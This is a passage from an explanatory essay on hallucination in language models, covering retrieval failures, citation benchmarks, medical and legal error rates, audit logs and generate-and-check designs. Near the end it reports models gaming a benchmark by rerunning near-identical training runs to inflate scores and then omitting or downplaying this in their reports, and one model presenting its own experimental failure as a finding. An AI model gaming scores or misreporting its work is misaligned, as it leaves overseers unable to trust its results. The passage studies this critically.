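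| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated citation | The model writes it from its parameters | Nothing by itself, though a reader can look it up | Whether the source exists |
| Retrieved citation | Software fetches the document and puts it in the context window | The document exists and the model had access to it | Whether the model used it, and whether it supports the claim |
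| Trace to training data | Researchers search the training text or measure its influence | The text was in the training data, or affected the answer | Whether the text is true |
| Log of steps | Software around the model records them as they happen | Which model, instructions and documents the system used | Whether the answer is right |

The most direct way to trace an answer to a training document would be to retrain the model without that document and see whether the answer changes. This would take about as much computation as the original training, so researchers use approximations. Even retraining can mislead. If a thousand pages say that Austin is the capital of Texas, removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, and the test would suggest that the model learned this fact from none of them.

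Searching the training text for passages that match the answer takes less computation, but outsiders can do it only if the developer publishes the text. A match also doesn't show that the model learned the fact from that passage. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models support their claims with sources, notes that an answer that contradicts Wikipedia may still agree with the training data, because the model may have learned the claim somewhere else. The test therefore requires models to quote their sources word for word, and treats a quotation that matches a real document as evidence that the model was drawing on it.

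### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation gets around the missing index by fetching documents first and having the model answer from them. The software cuts the documents into passages. As with stored memories, it compares a row of numbers for the tenant's question with a row for each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

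where q is the row for the question and d is the row for the passage. Passages about similar subjects tend to score close to 1. The software pastes the best matches into the context window, each with a label, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite the labels. It can then turn the labels into links. As long as it rejects any label it did not supply, every cited document exists. Some products search by keyword or use a web search engine instead, and some let the model write its own queries and choose which pages to open.

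The search may fetch the wrong document. If the city shortened the deadline from 30 days to 14 last year, the old and new versions of section 12 differ by one number and get almost the same search score. If the search returns the old version, the model will answer "30 days" and cite that version accurately.

The model may misread a document even when it has the right one. Section 12 might allow 14 days for appeals about rent and 30 for appeals about eviction, and the model might give the tenant the wrong deadline. It might also ignore the document and answer from its parameters, particularly if the old deadline appeared often in its training text. This may be uncommon when the passage is short and clear. In Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of similar scientists, supplying profiles of both removed nearly all the errors.

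The hardest failure for a reader to notice is a real citation attached to a claim that the document does not support. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and it cited the right paper with all the details correct. But the paper says that the answers should not change over time, so someone who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error.

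A simple formula shows how much depends on the search. If the software finds the right passage for a share r of the questions, then

error rate = (1 − r) × e(miss) + r × e(hit),

where e(miss) and e(hit) are the model's error rates without and with the right passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 90%, e(miss) is 60% and e(hit) is 5%. The overall error rate is then 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%, and more than half of the errors come from the tenth of the questions for which the search failed. A better model would help most if it noticed that the passages did not contain the answer and said so.

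Some tests measure only e(hit). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a ranking that the company Vectara has published since 2023, based on whether models stay faithful to the documents they receive. A buyer can't tell from a good score whether the product will find the right documents.

### Long answers with citations

Models with web search can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark in which an estimated 3% of the questions are faulty. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 scored 49% without search or the consistency check.

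HalluHard (February 2026) tests longer answers. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. A judging system picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDF files. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source is missing, wrongly identified or does not support it. In programming, where citations are rare, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it uses a package or function that does not exist. The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

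| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but Claude did slightly worse with search on programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions.

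For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the problem was the source itself. Subtracting that figure from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but does not support them.

| Model, research questions | Source missing or wrong | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
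| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references for both models. It also halved the unsupported claims for Claude, but left them almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which it could read. If this is right, much of GPT-5.2's failure came from the system running the model, and adding a tool that opens PDFs might fix it.

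A 30% hallucination rate includes true claims that cite the wrong page, so the share of false claims may be lower. The judging system also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had checked, its judgments matched theirs on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and both companies have since released stronger models, so current products probably do better. But a system that finds real sources can still misreport them, and users have less reason to be suspicious when the links work.

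Incorrect references could also carry over within a conversation. Depending on the model and subject, 3% to 20% of those in a first answer reappeared in later ones. The model's earlier answers were in its context window, and nothing marked them as less reliable than a document.

### Writing about a life with and without the records

A memoir is a good test of sources because the model cannot have learned most of the facts in training. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined a book of 366 daily anecdotes about Renze's life. OpenAI models had drafted the book in 2025 from a template, two example days and a quotation for each day. An AI auditor compared each anecdote with Renze's memoirs, talks and other records. It could confirm only 12. The records contradicted 19, and the rest could not be confirmed or contradicted. Many of the anecdotes placed invented scenes in real settings,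 such as a company where Renze had worked.

Renze then had two newer models write 60 of the days again from the same kind of input as in 2025. For a third version, one of these models also received relevant excerpts from the records and was told to use only confirmed material and admit when it did not know something.

| Version of the 60 days | Confirmed anecdotes | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original from 2025 | 1 | 98.3% |
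| GPT-5.4, no records | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no records | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts from the records | 10 | 83.3% |

The two versions without records had almost no chance of succeeding, because the models had almost no information about Renze's life. They show that newer models still invent a person's memories when prompted for them. The version with records is more informative. The excerpts helped, but five out of six anecdotes still failed the check. The template may be partly responsible, because it required an anecdote every day, even when the excerpts contained none.

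An anecdote that fails the check may still be true, because nobody records everything that happens to them. The raters were language models that saw only excerpts from the records, so they may have missed some confirmations. Renze discarded a first round of ratings because the rater had also generated the texts and knew which version was which. The study covers only one person. It supports a comparison between writing with and without documents better than it supports any particular error rate.

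### Tools for lawyers and doctors

Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research products that use retrieval. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The products predate the current generation of models, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests showed that access to a legal database was not enough to prevent errors.

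Users may not know whether a product has such access. Brinsa's commentary *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* discusses fake citations in eight court filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used the AI tool said she had thought it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations. It did neither, and she had mistaken generated citations for retrieved ones.

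Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into hospital record software. The tool wrote 706 summaries in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers developed and validated an automatic detector on 35 summaries, then used it to check every fact in the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven per summary. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the facts in the validation, which covered only five summaries.

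The tool had analysed an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but the figure alone doesn't show that, because medical notes often repeat one another and a good selection could be enough for a short summary. But if the summary lists no allergies, a doctor reading it cannot tell whether the patient has none or the tool never analysed the note that mentions one.

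Other medical studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted summaries by the older GPT-4 that contained at least one hallucination. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, counted responses. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a hospital pilot in which physicians gave feedback on AI-written discharge summaries.

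| Tool | What the researchers counted | Share with hallucinated content |
|---|---|---|
| Epic IP Insights | Single facts, checked by a detector | 11.8% of 40,452 |
| GPT-4, emergency department | Whole summaries | 42% of 100 |
| Decision support, African primary care | Whole responses | 3.4% of 1,469 |
| Discharge summaries, hospital pilot | Whole summaries, from physicians' feedback | 2% of 100 |

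The 42% for GPT-4 may be a better result than the 11.8% for the Epic tool, although it is higher. The Epic summaries contained about 60 facts each. At that length, if errors occur independently, an error rate of only 0.9% per fact would put at least one error in 42% of summaries, since 1 − 0.991^60 ≈ 0.42.

Definitions also differ. The African study counted inaccurate advice as hallucination, such as flagging an oxygen level as abnormal when it was normal for Nairobi's altitude. The hospital pilot counted factual mistakes (20%) and missing information (25%) separately. Its 2% hallucination figure also depends on what physicians noticed. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, although senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Physicians may therefore check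 a polished draft less even when it contains more errors.

### Why a count of court cases is not a rate

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

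That number does not show how often legal AI tools invent material. Calculating a rate would require dividing the number of filings with fabricated material by the number written with AI, and nobody knows the second figure. The first is incomplete too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out fake citations that both the judge and the other side missed, and those that a lawyer caught before filing. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

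Other collections count cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed cases, and counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. About 64% of the entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes, because that depends on how many filings each group wrote with AI.

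The trend may be more informative than the total. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which would end with about 200 at its current pace. More lawyers are also using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer cases despite more use would suggest that fabrication per filing has fallen, and Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

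Some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 in that period. If Charlotin dates cases by the court's decision, the rest must be older decisions he found later, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. Courts may also have stopped commenting on every fake citation.

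Errors may be changing in kind as well as becoming rarer. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Because the cases were real, checking that they existed would not have revealed the problem. The same kind of error remained in HalluHard after web search had removed most of the bad references. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were still the most common type of error up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. But courts can detect a missing case much more easily than a misdescribed one, so their decisions probably understate how often cases are misdescribed.

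### What an audit trail records

Citations are for the reader of an answer, while an audit trail is for someone who later has to find out how the system produced it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chat assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, which settings were active and who had approved them. At many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

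Ojewale and colleagues propose one chronological record for all of it. When the bank chooses a model, the record includes the exact version, the licence and the intended use. When the bank adapts the model, the record links the new version to its training data and test results. Prompts, document indexes and safety rules also get version numbers, because changing any of them can change the answers. The record includes approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them, so an investigator can see that a setting changed and who allowed it.

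To investigate a single answer, the operator also needs the user's question, the passages the software retrieved and the answer itself. The operator cannot reliably recover the answer later by running the system again on recorded inputs. When Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries from the Epic tool, only 32.7% were identical word for word and only 37.9% had the same meaning.

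Audit trails are weaker when the model comes from an outside provider. A bank can record the model's name, but the provider may change what runs under that name. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers update parameters and safety layers after release and operators change document collections, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want organisations to link their records to their suppliers' records through shared identifiers.

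### Making changes visible

A log is poor evidence if the organisation under investigation can quietly edit it. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different fingerprint. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H( h(i−1), entry(i) ).

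If someone changes entry 50 in a log of 1,000 so that it names a different model version, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Correcting that fingerprint changes the fingerprint of entry 51, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor with a copy of the original last fingerprint can recalculate the chain and see that something has changed.

The auditor's copy is essential because an operator who controls the entire log could change entry 50 and recalculate all the later fingerprints, leaving a chain that looks perfect. The operator therefore has to give recent fingerprints to an outsider regularly. Even then, the chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, or show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

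Permanent logs can also conflict with privacy. A patient may have the right to have a conversation deleted, but the operator cannot remove it from the middle of a hash chain without breaking the chain. One solution is to store the conversation elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the log. Deleting the conversation then leaves the chain intact, but investigators lose the text they would need to judge the model's answer.

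### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. As Ojewale and colleagues describe it, the logs should let regulators verify that a system operated according to its intended purpose and the law. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain.

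These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026), although Chaturvedi and colleagues write that they have applied since 2 August 2026. Until the new dates, operators in Europe keep such logs because of other rules or their own policies.

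### A complete record of a wrong answer

An audit log can be complete even when the answer it records is wrong. The bank's log might show an approved model, the correct prompt and up-to-date mortgage rules, yet the recommendation could still be unsuitable because the model misread the rules. Tamper protection does not help, because it only protects the log from alteration. The log also does not explain why the model misread the rules. Even if it includes the model's written reasoning, that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

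The objection is correct, but logs are still useful. An investigator who has only the wrong answer cannot tell whether the search or the model failed. If the log includes the retrieved passages, the investigator can check whether the right rule was among them. If the rule was missing, the bank should repair the search. Otherwise, it needs a different model, clearer documents or a check on the answers. The bank can also use the log to identify every other customer who received advice from the same version.

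There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Ojewale and colleagues support their design with invented scenarios and a small software library. These show that such records can be kept, but they don't show that investigators reach better conclusions with them. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effect. An experiment could give two groups of investigators the same failures, but give the logs to only one group, and compare how often each finds the cause.

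## How a checker can make an unreliable model reliable

A checker can stop a wrong answer before it reaches anyone, whereas a log helps people find out why the system gave the answer after someone may have acted on it. In a generate-and-check system, the model proposes an answer and a separate component accepts or rejects it using its own test. After a rejection, the system can run the model again or tell the user it has no answer.

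Pairing a model with a checker works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is a solution. The check works equally well whether the model reasoned its way to those numbers or guessed them.

### What a checker does to the error rate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. A checker passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 760 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 20 of the 780 accepted answers, or about 2.6%, are wrong. It rejects the other 220 answers (22% of the total), including 40 that were right.

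In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the checker passes a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then among the accepted answers

right / wrong = p/(1 − p) × a/b.

In the example, the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1 before checking. The checker multiplies them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which gives 38 to 1 for the answers it passes. A checker that passed a random half of all answers would reject 500 answers and multiply the odds by 1, leaving them at 4 to 1.

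Now suppose the checker makes many of the same mistakes as the model, perhaps because it is another language model trained on similar text, and passes 60% of the wrong answers. It then accepts 120 wrong answers along with the 760 right ones, so 13.6% of the answers it accepts are wrong. An operator who tested the checker only on right answers would not notice the problem, because it still passes 95% of them.

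The value of b has to be estimated from the errors that this particular model makes. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging texts. This doesn't show that a model can check itself, because the false texts in their test are random, while a model's own errors are falsehoods to which it assigned high probability. Asking the model the same question twice is a weak check for a similar reason, since the model may repeat its mistake.

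A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but adds nothing if the two always agree. If the second is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 1% of the wrong answers and about 90% of the right ones, so only 0.3% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

### Twenty steps in a row

Checking matters more when a task has many steps and one wrong step spoils the result. The table applies the same figures to a task with 20 steps.

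| Checker | Wrong steps among those accepted | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% |
| Passes 10% of wrong steps | 2.6% | 60% |
| Passes 60% of wrong steps | 13.6% | 5% |

The last column assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier error. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, more tasks will be error-free than the column shows. In the extreme case, the better checker's errors would all fall in the same 2.6% of tasks, and the other 97.4% would be correct.

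The table also assumes that the model tries again after each rejection. If it stopped at the first rejection, it would complete all 20 steps less than 1% of the time, even with the better checker. With retries, it needs about 26 attempts on average, if each new attempt also has an 80% chance of being right.

That last condition often fails, because a model may get the same question wrong every time. Suppose it always fails on the same 20% of questions and always succeeds on the rest, and the checker judges each attempt independently. With one attempt per question, 2.6% of accepted answers are wrong. With up to five attempts, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to 41% of the questions the model always fails, and the error rate among accepted answers rises to 9.3%. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts an answer to every question, so the error rate returns to the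 model's original 20%. The system therefore needs a limit on retries or a checker that hardly ever accepts a wrong answer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has checkers of that quality, such as Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and results already proved.

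Lean catches the kinds of fabrication that are hardest to spot in ordinary text. If a model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the proof fails because Lean finds nothing under that name. The proof also fails if the theorem exists but doesn't establish what the step requires. In ordinary text, models often cite real sources that don't support their claims, even when they can search the web.

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

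- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right.
- The code compiles, which dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that in the first day's checks, one checker, con-leche, accepted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in just over three minutes. A checker that let through 2.6% errors would be useless at this scale. If each declaration had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would have to be below about 7 in a billion for all of them to be correct with 99% probability. Lean can reach this because its kernel applies fixed rules and doesn't estimate how plausible a step looks.

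A kernel is a program and could have a bug, so the volunteers used several checkers. Some were written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, which made a bug in one unlikely to recur in the others. Two of the checkers have a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. According to the Lean community blog, the checks ran on an exported copy containing no executable code, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

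Sutherland also checked which axioms the main theorems depend on. Lean allows an author to declare new axioms or leave a gap marked "sorry", and a dishonest author could use either to assume the result. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms.

Even these checkers do not pass every correct proof. Older versions of two of them returned no result because they could not handle one kind of definition in the code. Another ran out of its permitted steps on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. In the earlier formula, a is a little below 1 and b is as close to zero as anyone knows how to make it. A rejection wastes some time, but the model or its user can repair and resubmit the proof, which is safe when wrong proofs essentially never pass.

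### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker cannot tell whether the formal statement expresses the theorem that people care about. The statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The hypothesis has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are known zeros of the zeta function. Without that exclusion the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. Excluding too much would be more dangerous. If the author added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1, the statement would be trivially true, because the zeta function has no zeros there. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it, but the Riemann hypothesis would remain open.

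People therefore have to read the statement, but not the 17 million lines that prove it. It also helps that someone other than the prover wrote the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the definition to Mathlib before this proof existed. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition.

Some of the other theorems in the release did not have this protection. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the formal statements clause by clause, points out that Mathlib supplied the statement about the zeta function, but the release contained its own statements about the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. Two of these need a strict inequality. Writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would have made them false, because there are exceptions on the boundary.

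A proof can also be valid without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. In its statement, the Lean community looks forward to work that will explain the new ideas. People or models will have to do that work by reading the proof, because a kernel's acceptance doesn't show which steps matter.

### Critics for plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and co-authors, made the general argument for generate-and-check. It argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but were good at proposing candidates. In the paper's framework, outside programs called critics test each plan. If a plan for stacking blocks tries to lift a block that has another on top, a critic reports the faulty step, the system adds the report to the prompt, and the model proposes another plan.

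The verdict on the models' own abilities was about the models of the time and may not hold for later ones, but the case for the framework does not depend on it. Any plan that passes is correct by the critics' rules, whether a weak or a strong model proposed it. However, a weak model might never propose a plan that passes, because critics can only reject bad plans, and their error messages may not be enough for the model to find a good one.

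Planning has a problem similar to the one with formal statements. The critics test a plan against a description of the world, which might specify which blocks are on which or how long a delivery takes. If the description omits a road closure, a plan that uses that road will pass. A delivery company has to keep its description up to date, unlike mathematicians, who can reuse a definition for years.

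### Checking references

No exact checker exists for most of what people ask language models. A bibliography seems easier to check than most text, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic checkers on 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error. Some errors were simple, such as a publication date in the future. Errors that gave a real paper the wrong authors or changed a word or two of its title were the hardest for most models to catch.

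Such checkers are in demand. An audit found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers that passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Another conference, ICLR 2026, used an automatic checker but reported that it wrongly flagged a significant share of references.

Depending on the tool, 4.3% to 70.2% of real references were wrongly flagged. When fakes are rare, even a low rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fake references in submitted papers, so the table applies their measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them fake.

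| Checker | Fakes flagged, of 20 | Real references flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Of the models working alone, Gemini had the most reliable flags, but it missed half of the fakes. For a conference, each flag is an accusation against a named author, so a person has to check every one. A flag has much less serious consequences in a writing assistant, which could simply drop the reference. Claude Opus 4.7 might suit that use better, because it would let through only about two fakes in 1,000 references, although 151 real ones would also be dropped.

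The errors were systematic, however. Most of the models tended to wrongly flag real papers newer than their training data. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real references from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the 12 models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of real papers from the later period. An assistant that relied on one of these checkers would remove most of the recent research from a bibliography, and retrying would not restore it.

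Two Claude models whose training ended later than the others' did not have this problem. They may be better at recognising that an unfamiliar paper can be real, or they may have seen these papers in training. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. If familiarity is the reason, they will start to fail on papers published after their training ended. Reminding a model when its training ended reduced the false flags, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict.

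Searching databases more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of false flags and hardly changed GPT-5.1's already high rate, although it should help with recent papers. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database covers only part of the literature. Kim and colleagues blame how the system used the searches, not the models or the databases. They recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from every database and leaving other doubtful cases to a person.

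A two-stage system gave the best results. A conventional program compared each reference with databases and marked it as verified, false or uncertain, and only the uncertain ones went to a language model. The system caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real references. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper bound on its performance. Most of the fake references were artificial, and naturally occurring fakes may contain different errors.

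Checkers that run on a company's servers can change without notice. The model named Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Rewording the instructions shifted a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. An operator who relies on such a checker has to keep measuring a and b.

These tools check only whether the details of a reference are right, not whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. The definition of a fake reference is also uncertain, and a different tool ranks first if a real paper cited with the wrong conference does not count as fake.

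### Judging research ideas

The quality of a research proposal cannot be looked up in a database or proved. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with an experienced researcher's. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was correct 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model's score could be explained by guessing.

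A checker that passes 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones would multiply the odds that a proposal is good by only 1.5, compared with 9.5 for the good checker in the first example. If half of the proposals were good before checking, 60% of the accepted ones would be good.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that part of the weakness comes from how the operator runs the models.

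Only Fable 5 became consistently more accurate with more computing, going from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the maximum. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5, did not match its score.

The human standard is uncertain. When the researchers first scored the proposals on their own, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement reached 77% only after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept the cases with strong confidence and a clear difference in scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither side made a serious effort, since people spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. The schedule in the paper also works out to about ten minutes per proposal. With more time, people and models might both do better, and the gap between them could widen or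 narrow.

### When a model checks its own work

Many systems use the same model to produce work and to judge it, so the producer and the judge almost certainly share blind spots. Models used as judges also tend to rate their own output more highly, so they may accept their own wrong answers.

Stronger models may not remove this preference. Queen and Zou found that it has grown, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce it. A judge from another company might favour the work less, but it was probably trained on much of the same text and may share other errors.

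The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from an earlier round of these tests that the model should have caught. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone checking only whether the conclusion matched the data would have accepted it, because the data did show the failures and the fault was in the experiment's setup.

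A model can influence a numerical score less easily than it can flatter a judge, but it can exploit the score's random variation by trying repeatedly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a better way to train language models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a higher score. This is the retry problem from the 20-step example, with the benchmark as the checker. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

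After correcting for this, Epoch found no improvement from Fable 5's method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a human-developed technique, once Epoch also accounted for how much the method slowed training. The researchers had to examine each result themselves to find this out, which removed part of the benefit of having a model do the research.

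## The argument for treating models as components

A checker is one of several parts that developers put around a language model. The argument that the model should itself be only one part of a larger system has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models fabricate, keep nothing between sessions and give unreliable accounts of their own reasons.
2. Changing the model alone will not remove these failures.
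3. Other parts can supply what the model lacks.
4. The combined system is more reliable than the model, and easier to inspect.
5. People should therefore design, test and regulate the system, with the model as one part of it.

The failures described in the first premise are real, though newer models fabricate much less than older ones. The other premises are harder to establish, and people who accept the conclusion do not all rely on the same ones.

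### Who has made the argument

In August 2021, researchers at Stanford University introduced the name "foundation model" in a report. Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), objected that a foundation has to be reliable. A programmer can build a word processor on an operating system because the operating system stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, was far less reliable. When given a story in which someone accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died.

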